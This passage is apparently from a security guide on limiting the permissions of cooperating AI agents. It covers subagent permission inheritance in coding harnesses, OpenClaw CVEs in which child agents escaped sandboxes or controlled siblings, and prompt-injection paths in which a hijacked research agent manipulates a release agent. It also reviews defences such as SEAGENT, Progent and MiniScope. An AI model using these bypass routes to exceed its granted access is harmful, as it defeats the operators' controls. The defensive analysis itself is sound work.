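Each Claude Code agent runs in a permission mode. In `default` mode it asks the user before sensitive actions, `acceptEdits` approves file edits automatically, `plan` allows only reading, and `bypassPermissions` skips the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent whose file sets `acceptEdits` can edit without asking even if its parent is in `default` mode and has to ask. A subagent can skip all prompts only if the main conversation already does.

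A child agent's file can't always give it a stricter mode than the main conversation. If the main conversation is in `acceptEdits`, `bypassPermissions` or `auto` (in which a classifier reviews actions), the child runs in that mode whatever its file specifies. For example, if a developer defines a reviewer in `plan` mode and later switches the main conversation to `bypassPermissions` to save time, the reviewer also loses its read-only restriction. Restricting the reviewer through its list of tools is safer because the list doesn't depend on the mode.

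A child's settings can give agents more access than the developer intended. A child whose file has no tool list gets nearly every tool. Claude Code silently ignores misspelt field names, so if the developer writes `disallowedTool` for `disallowedTools`, the child keeps the tools that line was meant to remove. Giving a child persistent memory turns on its tools for writing and editing files. A child's file can also connect it to tool servers that the main conversation lacks, and a hijacked parent can then reach those servers through the child.

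Child agents in Claude Code can start children of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A child's default tools come from the main conversation's set, so a read-only reviewer may be able to start an agent that can edit. Anthropic recommends removing the `Agent` tool, which starts other agents, from a reviewer that should stay read-only. Listing permitted agent types after the tool's name, as in `Agent(worker)`, doesn't help because Claude Code ignores that list in a child's definition.

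In Codex, a child agent inherits any setting that the file defining it omits, including the sandbox mode. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as it stood in May 2026, the file can override the same settings as an ordinary session. *Subagents* describes no check that the resulting settings are tighter than the parent's. The user's choices during the session take precedence over the file. If the user starts Codex with `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox, a child defined as read-only also loses that restriction. By default, a child can't start further children.

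OpenClaw treats the parent's permissions as a ceiling. An agent can start a child under its own settings or, if the operator permits it, under another agent's. Either way:

tools(child) = (tools(agent whose settings it uses) ∩ tools(parent)) − tools denied to children

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* lists the configuration tool, the scheduler and the tool for messaging other sessions among those always denied to sub-agents. It applies these denials even to visible sessions, which are persistent and accept typed input from a user. However, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* exempts visible sessions from the built-in denials, so an operator who relies on the denials in those sessions should test them.

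A child agent's sandbox setting is `inherit` by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, the alternative, `require`, makes the request fail unless the child will run in a sandbox. The parent agent supplies this setting when it starts the child, so a hijacked parent could leave out `require`. `inherit` therefore has to be safe by itself, which it was not in early 2026.

### Children that escaped their limits

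Three OpenClaw vulnerabilities from 2026 show how a ceiling can fail:

- CVE-2026-32048: a sandboxed agent could start a child under another agent whose sandbox was off, and the child then ran outside any sandbox. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes the repair in version 2026.3.1, which refuses the request if the parent has a sandbox and the child wouldn't.
- CVE-2026-32915: a low-privilege child could redirect or stop a sibling started by the same parent, and the sibling then acted with its own broader tools. Version 2026.3.11 limits each agent to controlling its own descendants and by default removes the control tool from agents at the bottom of the tree, according to OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026).
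- CVE-2026-44997: a restricted child could start a session in an external harness, such as Claude Code, that didn't inherit its limits on depth, number of children and which agents it could control or start. Version 2026.4.22 passes those limits on, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints*.

The second of these is a confused deputy inside one harness, because the low-privilege child used its sibling's tools rather than gaining any itself. Until version 2026.3.22, a related flaw let agents at the bottom of the tree send messages to sessions outside their assigned scope, as GCVE's *GHSA-X2CM-HG9C-MF5W* (2026) records.

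In the other two cases, the parent's limits were correct, but OpenClaw's code didn't pass them on for every way of starting a child agent. Child programs inherit Landlock's restrictions automatically, but a harness has to copy its own rules to each child agent. A developer who adds a new way to start agents can forget to include that step. An operator can test each method by having a restricted agent start a child and asking the child to use a forbidden tool.

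### Agents that can message each other

A limit on child agents' permissions doesn't apply to agents that are already running. By default, OpenClaw lets agents outside a sandbox read every agent's sessions and send messages to them. If the workstation's agents used this default, the hijacked research agent could search the release agent's conversations to learn how the developer phrases a release request, then send the release agent a request worded the same way.

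OpenClaw doesn't count this as a vulnerability, because it treats each gateway as one trust boundary. Its security audit reports the default as informational and raises it to a warning only if the configuration suggests that its users have different levels of trust. The developer on the workstation is a single user, so the audit might not warn about the research agent.

Two groups of settings limit an agent's access to other sessions. `tools.sessions.visibility` controls which sessions it can reach. With `self`, the agent can reach only the current session. With `agent`, it can reach all of its own sessions. With `tree`, it can reach the current session and the sessions it has started, including those that run under other agents. `tools.agentToAgent` can limit contact to listed pairs of agents or turn it off, but an agent can still reach child sessions it started if visibility is `tree` or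 `all`.

A sandbox around the research agent doesn't stop other agents from contacting the release agent, so the developer should also restrict which agents can contact each other. A hijacked research agent can still influence the coding agent through the shared notes folder, which none of these settings affects.

### Permissions that shrink along a chain

Hardy's compiler went wrong because the system checked only the deputy's permissions. A system can check the requester's too. Red Hat built a demonstration in which an agent acting for a user gets only the permissions they both have:

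effective = P(user) ∩ P(agent)

In the demonstration, Bob is allowed to read finance and administration documents, and an agent called `summarizer-tech` is allowed to read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only finance documents, so he can reach two of the five documents through it, compared with three directly. Another agent has access to every department's documents, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he can't read them himself.

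The rule extends to agents that call other agents:

effective = P(user) ∩ P(agent 1) ∩ … ∩ P(agent *n*)

Suppose Alice and `summarizer-tech` may both read engineering and finance documents, while `reviewer-ops` may read engineering and administration documents. Alice asks `summarizer-tech` for a summary, and it asks `reviewer-ops` for a second opinion. The intersection of the three sets of permissions is {engineering}, so the reviewer can't open a finance report even though Alice and the summarizer both can.

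A service needs the identity of every user and agent in the chain to compute this. The simplest arrangement, impersonation, passes Alice's token to each agent. Every agent then has all her permissions, and the log names only Alice. Red Hat instead uses tokens that name the user and the agents. When `summarizer-tech` acts for Alice, the token names the agent and contains an inner entry for her. When it hands work to `reviewer-ops`, the new token names the reviewer and nests the previous entries inside, so an investigator can trace the request back to Alice.

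Red Hat cites an internet standard for this, RFC 8693, but arranges the fields in the opposite order. The standard puts the user in the main field and the current agent in the inner one. It also bars services from basing access decisions on earlier agents in the chain, which are listed only for information. A service that followed the standard would misread Red Hat's tokens and wouldn't compute the intersection for the whole chain. A developer who wants the chain rule has to make sure every service applies it.

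Red Hat's system also refuses any request that can't be traced to a user. This would block the nameless requests that other software assigns to a default agent. It would also block scheduled jobs, such as a nightly release, unless the operator names a person responsible for each one.

The intersection rule prevents the confused deputy problem on the workstation, but only if each request records the agents behind it. If the research agent asks the release agent to publish, the chain is the developer, the research agent and the release agent. The research agent lacks permission to publish, so the rule blocks the request, however persuasive the message is. But if the research agent leaves a note, and the coding agent reads it an hour later while working on the developer's request, the chain includes only the developer and the coding agent, so the research agent's limits don't apply.

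### The hand-off that intersection blocks

Now suppose nothing has gone wrong. The developer asks the coding agent to fix a bug and get the fix released. The coding agent edits the repository and asks the release agent to publish. In the access matrix, they have these permissions:

- coding agent: read notes, read repository, write repository
- release agent: read repository, use publishing token

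The developer has all of these permissions, so the effective permissions are the intersection of the two agents' sets, {read repository}. The release agent can read the fix but can't publish it.

Strict intersection always removes the permission that justified the hand-off. If an operator creates a specialised agent *b* so that agent *a* doesn't need some permission *p*, then *p* is in P(*b*) but not in P(*a*), so it can't be in P(*a*) ∩ P(*b*). Rules that cap a child at its parent's permissions, including Muruaga's first theorem and OpenClaw's ceiling, have the same effect when the coding agent starts the release agent as its child.

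Intersection causes no trouble when an agent delegates for some other reason, such as splitting up a long search. A developer can also avoid the problem by asking the release agent directly, so that the coding agent isn't in the chain. This works well for occasional releases, but the developer has to relay every request from one agent to the other.

To keep the hand-off automatic, the system has to allow some action outside the intersection:

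effective = (P(*a*) ∩ P(*b*)) ∪ H(*a*, *b*)

H(*a*, *b*) is the set of actions that agent *a* can't take itself but may get agent *b* to take. The safety of the arrangement depends on how small H is and who controls it.

**Approval.** The harness can hold the publication until the developer approves it. The authority then comes from the developer, who is allowed to publish, and not from the coding agent's request. If the research agent sends an unexpected request, the developer can refuse it. The approval has to come through the harness's own prompt, because an agent can falsely claim that the developer has already agreed. Claude Code attaches a notice to each child agent's report saying that any approval claimed in it carries no authority from the user.

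An approval should cover publishing one exact version of a package, identified by a hash of its contents so that nobody can change the package afterwards. Products can apply approvals more broadly. In Claude Code, if a background child asks for permission and the user's answer lasts for the session, it also applies to the main conversation and the rest of the session. If an action in Codex needs approval when no user can answer, the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. A developer who has approved many routine releases may also approve the next one without reading it.

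The release agent's publishing tool can use a narrow request format that has fields for a package name and a commit (a saved version of the code) but doesn't allow free text. Before publishing, ordinary code checks that the package is on a fixed list and that the commit is on the main branch and has passed its tests and human review. H then contains only "publish a reviewed version of this package". A hijacked coding agent could get a version published too early, but it could get code of its choice published only if that code had passed review.

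Checking the values in a request matters more than the request's form, because a well-formed request can carry a malicious value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. A homeowner asked an agent to grant door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The plan was correct and the attacker couldn't change it, but the message also contained the attacker's ID, and the agent granted access to that ID. The system therefore has to compare each field with a source that the attacker can't edit, which on the workstation means a review record that the agents can't write to.

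OpenClaw's `delegateToolsTo` setting grants a similar but much less detailed exception. In OpenClaw's example, an intake agent that can't run commands or edit files may hand work to a coding agent that can. The operator names the permitted target, and neither agent can extend the exception to a third one. The exception lifts only the denials in the intake agent's own rules and leaves shared denials in place. But the request is still free text, so H contains everything the coding agent can do. A hijacked intake agent could ask for any command that the coding agent's policy allows. The setting is better suited to an intake agent that only the owner can message than to one that answers strangers.

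**Tokens that can only lose permissions.** Hardy's paper argues for capabilities, which combine the name of an object with the right to use it. A deputy then acts with the right that came with the request instead of its own. For agents, an attenuating token does something similar, because anyone who holds it can add restrictions to it but nobody can remove them. Zhou and Zhang list two systems that use such tokens, AIP and CAPMAS. The second uses a design called macaroons, which works like this:

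*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, and *K* is a key known only to the service that issues and checks the token. The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and the last value of *s*. To add a restriction, a holder uses that last value as the key to compute the next value of *s*. Removing a restriction would require the value of *s* from before it was added, which the token no longer contains and the holder can't feasibly work out.

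Suppose the publishing service accepts only requests with such a token. When the developer assigns the bug, the harness gives the coding agent a token for publishing one package, restricted so that only the release agent may present it. The coding agent further restricts the token to the commit it has finished and passes it to the release agent. The release agent presents the token to the publishing service, which checks every restriction and accepts the request. If the research agent asks the release agent to publish something, it has no token to send, so the release agent can't make a request that the service will accept.

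This allows the hand-off without giving the release agent a standing permission that others can misuse. But the developer's authority passes through the coding agent, so an attacker who hijacks that agent can choose the commit. To protect as well as the narrow form does, the token must also require that the commit has passed review. An agent that adds a restriction may also keep the earlier, wider copy of the token. Zhou and Zhang point out that a model may decide what the first token permits, in which case the cryptography stops the permissions from growing but can't correct an initial grant that was too wide.

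For three agents in one harness, the narrow form with a review check is probably the best choice. The harness can see who asked whom, so the request doesn't need to carry proof. Tokens become useful when the release agent runs on another machine or belongs to another team. Approval is worth adding for releases that many people install, as long as the prompts are rare enough for the developer to read them.

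### Withdrawing a delegation

A delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan or lost its own permission. VERA, a mechanism that Zhou and Zhang describe in their survey, handles this with a graph in which each agent is a node and each delegation is a revocable arrow. An agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of valid delegations leads to it.

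Suppose the developer has authorized the release agent directly and has also authorized the coding agent, which delegates to the release agent. The paths are:

- developer → release agent
- developer → coding agent → release agent

If the coding agent starts behaving oddly, the developer can revoke its authorization. This removes the second path, but the release agent can still publish when the developer asks it directly. Without the first path, the release agent would lose its access too.

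Under this rule, removing one agent doesn't disable everything it used, but the rule gives the wrong result if the shared agent is the compromised one. Revoking the coding agent's delegation doesn't stop a hijacked release agent, which still has the direct path. The developer has to revoke every delegation that leads to the release agent.

Revocation also has to apply to pending actions. When an operator removes a `delegateToolsTo` grant, OpenClaw rejects pending actions that relied on it, but it doesn't undo actions that have already begun. Attenuating tokens are harder to revoke because a service can verify one without checking whether the grant still stands. The service needs a list of revoked tokens, or the tokens need to expire within minutes.

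### SEAGENT

Intersection and tokens both depend on agents passing requests through channels that record the history. SEAGENT, built by Ji and colleagues, instead tracks how information moves between agents and tools, and blocks a tool call if something untrustworthy could have led to it.

Its formal model contains agents, tools, users and databases. An agent's inputs are user queries, tool results and text retrieved from databases. Its actions are tool calls and messages to other agents. At each step, the agent's function takes the agent's context and new inputs, and returns a set of actions and a written reply. A round begins with a user's query and ends when no agent produces a new action.

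For a query *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. Privilege escalation occurs if any agent takes an action τ such that

τ ∉ *T*(*q*)

This definition is stricter than an access policy. If the developer asks for a summary of the notes, publishing a package is an escalation even if the release agent has full permission to publish it. But nobody knows *T*(*q*) in advance, so SEAGENT can't test the definition directly and relies on rules about suspicious paths.

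Ji and colleagues derive five routes of attack from the kinds of input and action: a malicious user's query, a hostile tool result, a poisoned database, a message from another agent, and a tool call by an untrusted agent. They assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy and that agents misbehave only when hostile text prompts them to.

#### The information-flow graph

During each round, SEAGENT builds a graph with an arrow for every transfer of information. If a user asks the research agent a question, it draws an arrow from the user to the agent. Reading a web page adds an arrow from the web tool back to the agent, and a message to the release agent adds another. When the release agent tries to publish, the graph contains this path:

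web tool → research agent → release agent → publishing tool

Before the tool runs, SEAGENT compares the graph with its policies, which refer to labels rather than particular agents. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases also have labels for trustworthiness. One policy blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path. Another blocks moderately or highly sensitive writing and execution if unfiltered text from outside appears earlier on the path. The second policy should stop the publication here, even though the research agent is labeled "trusted".

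A policy can also require the user's approval, which the user may give once or permanently for that pattern. If no policy matches, SEAGENT allows the action instead of denying it by default, so a mislabeled tool could pass unnoticed.

SEAGENT clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each round so that a web search in the morning doesn't make every sensitive action in the afternoon look suspicious. It keeps past queries and tool results, along with their origins, in a separate memory. When a new query needs an old result, a model retrieves it and SEAGENT restores the matching arrows to the graph.

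#### Tests

Ji and colleagues tested SEAGENT's security with two collections of attacks. The first, InjecAgent, has 80 tools, and they extended it with attacks through poisoned databases. The second, AgentDojo, has 74 tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. They compared SEAGENT with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool and checks its use against a plan.

| Attacks that succeeded | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
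|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, hostile tool results | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

The ranges span different categories of harm and, for IsolateGPT, different entry points for the poisoned text. The zeros are impressive, but they depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them. The team also wrote its policies to match the kinds of attack it was testing.

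There is much less evidence that SEAGENT stops confused deputy attacks. No large collection of such attacks existed, so Ji and colleagues tested a single scenario, in which SEAGENT blocked a trusted agent's tool call because an unverified agent had asked for it. They didn't test attacks by malicious users, but argue that keeping each user's history separate prevents them.

To measure false positives, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of 214 harmless tasks with 52 tools. SEAGENT blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools, and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. IsolateGPT blocked 5.26% of the tasks that needed one tool, 18.31% of those that needed two, and 5.88% of those that needed three or more. SEAGENT's errors came from two tasks in which an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted.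 That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker's text trigger sensitive actions, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAGENT's overhead comes mainly from its memory. With the memory off, its tasks took about as long as the unprotected agent's (9 to 13 seconds, compared with 10 to 16). With the memory on, they used about a third more tokens and took between 1.6 and 3.2 times as long. Average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The drop was larger on tasks with two tools, from 74.39% to 50%.

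SEAGENT did better in longer conversations between several agents. In a simulated travel service with nine agents, it cut token use by 32%, and success rose from 72% to 74%. In a simulated mortgage service with five agents, it cut token use by 39%, and success rose from 52% to 63%. It used fewer tokens because its memory passes on only the relevant history. Checking the policies took less than a hundredth of a second. However, these runs had no labels and enforced no policies, so they don't show how often SEAGENT would block legitimate work between agents.

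That rate could be high on the workstation. If the developer makes a single request to research a library, change the code and publish a release, the path to the publishing tool begins at a web page, so SEAGENT's policy would block the release, much as strict intersection does. The developer could change the policy from "deny" to "ask", but that would bring back the problems of approval.

If the developer instead makes three separate requests, SEAGENT may miss an attack. The research agent saves its notes in one round and the coding agent reads them in another. The policy on outside text applies to tools labelled as external, and a tool that reads a local folder wouldn't have that label. Labelling the folder as a source of unfiltered outside text would fix this, but SEAGENT would then stop the coding agent from editing the repository after it had read any note. Because the labels are fixed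 in advance, SEAGENT would treat a note from a hostile page the same as any other note.

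## Deciding which permissions each agent needs

The first four premises of the containment argument imply that a hijacked agent stays within its own permissions. The fifth is that those permissions are few enough for the operator to tolerate their misuse. Sandboxes and signatures can't guarantee the fifth, because someone has to decide what goes into each row of the access matrix. This looks easy on the workstation, where each agent has one job and two or three permissions. It is harder when a role covers many kinds of task, or when nobody knows in advance what a task will require.

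### Unused privilege

Unused privilege is the share of an agent's permissions that its current task doesn't need. If the agent holds the set *G* and the task needs the set *N*, then

unused privilege = |*G* − *N*| ÷ |*G*|

where the bars stand for the number of permissions in a set.

Suppose a role covers three tasks, which need permissions {a, b}, {a, c, d} and {a, e}. A fixed role has to hold all five permissions, so 60% of them go unused during the first task, 40% during the second and 60% during the third. But a reviewer who only asks whether the role ever uses each permission will find nothing to remove.

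An agent can have far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools, so about 95% of the tools are unused, and the assistant can also reach repositories it doesn't need. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that limiting access matters because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever its reasoning.

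A plain count treats every permission as equally dangerous. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agent defences, weights unneeded actions by the harm they could do. A reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a calendar, has a weight of 1. An irreversible action that affects other people or moves money has a weight of 27. Suppose e is permission to publish a package, with a weight of 27, and the other four permissions weigh 1 each. The first task then leaves 29/31 of the weight unused, or 94%, while the third leaves 3/31, or 10%. By plain count, both leave 60% unused. Permission e accounts for most of the weight, so it is the one to move to another agent or put behind an approval.

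A low score doesn't show that premise 5 is true, because an agent that reads strangers' web pages and publishes packages might use every permission it has and still be too dangerous to run.

Unused privilege also tends to grow. If the developer adds permission f for a one-off job and never removes it, the share of permissions that the first task doesn't use rises from 3/5 to 4/6. If the second task is later discontinued, c, d and f are no longer needed. This gradual accumulation, called role drift, is hard to notice because every request still passes its check, so *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping an agent to least privilege over its lifetime. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

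### Four ways to choose permissions

| Basis for the policy | Result | Who or what the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge of the role | A fixed list | The author of the list |
| Logs of past use | A list of what the agent has used | The log, and the agent's behaviour during that period |
| The task description | A new list for each task | Whoever worded the task, and the model that interprets it |
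| A proposed plan | The permissions for those steps | Whoever chooses or approves the plan |

A handwritten list of permissions suits an agent with a narrow role, because a person can read all of it. Its author can easily make it too broad by listing tools without limiting their arguments. In one banking task from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent reads a landlord's notice of a rent increase and has to change the amount of standing order 7. The same notice contains an attacker's instruction to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of tool names has to allow both or neither.

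Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of tool calls that AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks didn't need, then checked which ones different permission policies would allow. A policy that listed exactly the tools each task needed still allowed 35.5% of these calls, weighted by harm. Fixing the arguments as well reduced that to 0.2%, but it blocked 9% of the calls that a typical task needed.

A developer can derive an agent's permissions from logs by running it under a broad policy for a while, recording which permissions it uses and removing the rest. But the log may include actions the agent should not have taken. If someone hijacks the research agent during the trial, the permissions the attacker used become part of the agent's policy. The trial can also miss rare but necessary actions. If the release agent publishes once every four weeks, a two-week log will miss the publication half the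 time.

Parkinson and colleagues propose using logs to start a review, not to set the policy directly. The system suggests adding an extra permission to the agent's standing set if many recent tasks needed it, and removing permissions that have gone unused. The owner decides, because a permission the agent often needs may still be unsafe for it to hold permanently.

Past decisions can also train a predictor. Permission Assistant, one of the systems in the *Ajar* tests, predicts whether a user would allow a given call. Adding a history of decisions reduced the share of unneeded calls it allowed from 8.1% to 2.2%, but also reduced the share of needed calls it allowed from 96.1% to 87.7%. That history came from the benchmark's correct answers, so a real one would probably help less.

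An agent's permissions can be based on its task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The policy should let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system needs a new policy. It can either clear the conversation first, which loses useful context, or write the policy while the conversation still contains the issue's text, which may come from a stranger.

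The coding harness in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task, and subagents get their permissions from within that ceiling. It does this before any repository text or tool output is available, so a hostile file can't influence the ceiling, but the model has to predict what the task will need without having seen the code.

The system can base an agent's permissions on a plan that lists the calls the agent intends to make, so it doesn't have to guess them. But if the agent writes the plan, a hijacked agent can add steps, and the permissions will cover those steps too unless someone objects.

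### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that derives a policy from the task and revises it as the agent works:

1. Before the agent acts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules that limit tools and their arguments.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and can try something else.
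3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the call's result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the new policy with the old one.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

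*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent can narrow a policy on its own, but any other change needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so Progent has to request permission for the extra tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can narrow the policy to that recipient. If another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy would have to expand again, and the approver can refuse.

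*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver prevents Progent from doing this silently, but the approver can still make the wrong decision.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, it cut the share from 39.9% to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% under the initial policy alone and 0% with a careful human reviewer. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The paper gives no figures for added time or tokens, although step 3 can add two model calls for every tool call.

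These attack rates don't describe current models. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate under a loose policy, because an agent that ignores an injection never makes the call that would test the policy. Sharma and colleagues reran Progent with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies. The agent completed 87.6% of the ordinary tasks with or without Progent. But the policies allowed 10.3% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, and in 34 of 609 attacks they would have allowed every call the attacker needed. When the team stopped Progent from updating its policies, the share of unneeded calls allowed rose to 16%, so narrowing the policy during the task helps.

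Progent can apply one policy to a whole group of agents or a separate policy to each. Shi and colleagues tested a coordinator with six specialists under a single policy, because all of them worked for the same user. Their test therefore doesn't show that separate policies work better.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions for a plan. Online services such as Gmail group their operations into OAuth scopes, which are bundles of permissions that a user can grant to a program without giving it a password. Several scopes may cover the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar, so the system has to choose between scopes.

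Picking the narrowest scope for each operation can give a worse result than choosing them together. Suppose a plan has two operations. Scope A covers the first operation and three others, scope B covers the second and three others, and scope C covers both and three others. The narrowest choices are A and B, which together authorize eight operations, but C alone authorizes five. MiniScope treats this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers:

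minimise 4*x*(A) + 4*x*(B) + 5*x*(C)

subject to *x*(A) + *x*(C) ≥ 1 and *x*(B) + *x*(C) ≥ 1

Each *x* is 1 if the system selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The two conditions ensure that the selected scopes cover both operations, and the solution is C.

Each scope's weight is the number of operations it authorizes, so reading an event counts as much as deleting one unless the operator changes the weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes could have the same total weight but expose different data, and comparing the totals can't determine which data the user would rather expose.

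MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope that the plan needs and the agent lacks. The user can refuse, or allow the scope once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and checks every call before forwarding it. If an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, the revised plan needs a scope for deletion, and the user sees a request that doesn't fit the task.

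Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-generated requests for ten real applications. The scopes GPT-5 chose authorized, on average, between 3% and 12% more operations than MiniScope's. Those chosen by the open model Qwen 3 authorized between 28% and 119% more. For requests involving several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, while having GPT-5 choose the scopes increased it to 20.50 seconds and cost about six cents per request. MiniScope's solver also showed that ChatGPT's Gmail connector, as of late 2025, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The 18 unneeded operations (36%) included changing and deleting emails.

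The tests didn't measure attack success or task completion, so they can't show whether MiniScope protects users better than Progent. MiniScope's limits are coarser than Progent's. Once a user has allowed the agent to send email, an attacker can choose the recipient without triggering a new permission request, whereas a Progent rule can restrict the agent to a specific recipient.

### Choosing the plan first

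MiniScope minimises the permissions for whatever plan it receives. Zhou and Zhang argue that this is too late, because every permission in a plan may be indispensable to that plan and still be unnecessary for the task. Their suggestion that an agent first look for a plan within its existing permissions amounts to finding a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(*g*) and *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here Π_q(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to quality *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is the set the agent already has. If no such plan exists, the user can accept a lower standard or clarify the task instead of granting more permissions.

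Suppose the developer asks the coding agent to check whether the project uses libraries with known security flaws. The agent could do this in two ways:

- Local plan: read the repository, read a downloaded database of flaws, and run a scanner.
- Outside plan: read the repository and upload it to a scanning service.

If the agent gets exactly the permissions its plan needs, unused privilege is 0% for both the local plan and the outside plan. Counting permissions favours the outside plan, which needs two while the local plan needs three, even though the outside plan gives the source code to another company. Zhou and Zhang are right on this task, because no measure that takes the plan as given can detect the unnecessary disclosure.

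The local plan isn't always better, though. If the project is already public, uploading it reveals nothing, while a local scanner that runs the project's build scripts could execute hostile code. The service might also find flaws that the local scanner misses, so someone has to decide how good the scan needs to be. Zhou and Zhang accept that some plans can't be ranked, and suggest showing the user the trade-offs.

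The agent shouldn't make this choice unaided. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. A hijacked agent would choose whichever plan suits the attacker. The developer should withhold permission to upload from the start, so the agent has to find a local plan or ask. It also helps to tell the agent what the policy allows. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that a planner that took the policy into account completed more tasks with less human oversight than defences that enforced the same policy without informing the planner.

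### Upkeep and approvals

Narrow permissions take work. An operator with ten agents and twenty resources has 200 matrix cells to consider, or 1,000 if each agent does five kinds of task with different needs. If access is denied by default, most cells can stay empty, but someone still has to notice when one is wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging narrow permissions by the wrongful denials, delays and burden on users they cause, as well as by the attacks they stop.

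Shared rules shouldn't be copied into every agent's policy, because the copies soon differ. Progent keeps them in generic policies that apply to every task. A company, a developer and a user can each write one, and a lower-ranked policy can't override a prohibition in a higher-ranked one. However, broad permissions in a generic policy can prevent tighter restrictions for particular tasks. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues used a generic policy to allow non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so task-specific policies couldn't block them.

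Approval prompts shift the work to users. One vendor, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who almost always have good reason to say yes will find it hard to stay alert for a request they should refuse.

Broader permissions reduce the number of prompts but give agents more access they don't use. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One of them saw four times as many prompts when each operation needed its own permission. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold.

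Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for a limited time. Each agent has a small standing set of permissions and draws on a gradually refilling budget to borrow more. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of the budget. In one simulation, an agent fixing a build borrows read access, adds write access once it finds the fault, and returns both when it finishes. It holds write access for 6 minutes, compared with 20 if it had requested everything at the start. In another simulation, the owner receives a hijacked agent's requests for 22 private repositories as a single prompt, and the requests look odd because the agent's task is to summarise public issues. The system should use its own records to describe the task and the request in the prompt, because a hijacked agent could give a false explanation.

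Nobody has yet tested this budget with real agents, and its numbers are illustrative. Making access expire is already standard advice, as in AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*.

### When to add another agent

An operator can also reduce unused privilege by splitting a role. If the role's three tasks need permissions {a, b}, {a, c, d} and {a, e}, giving each task its own agent reduces unused privilege to 0%. But if a is permission to read the open web and e is permission to publish, the third agent still combines the two permissions that most need separating. The operator also has more agents to maintain.

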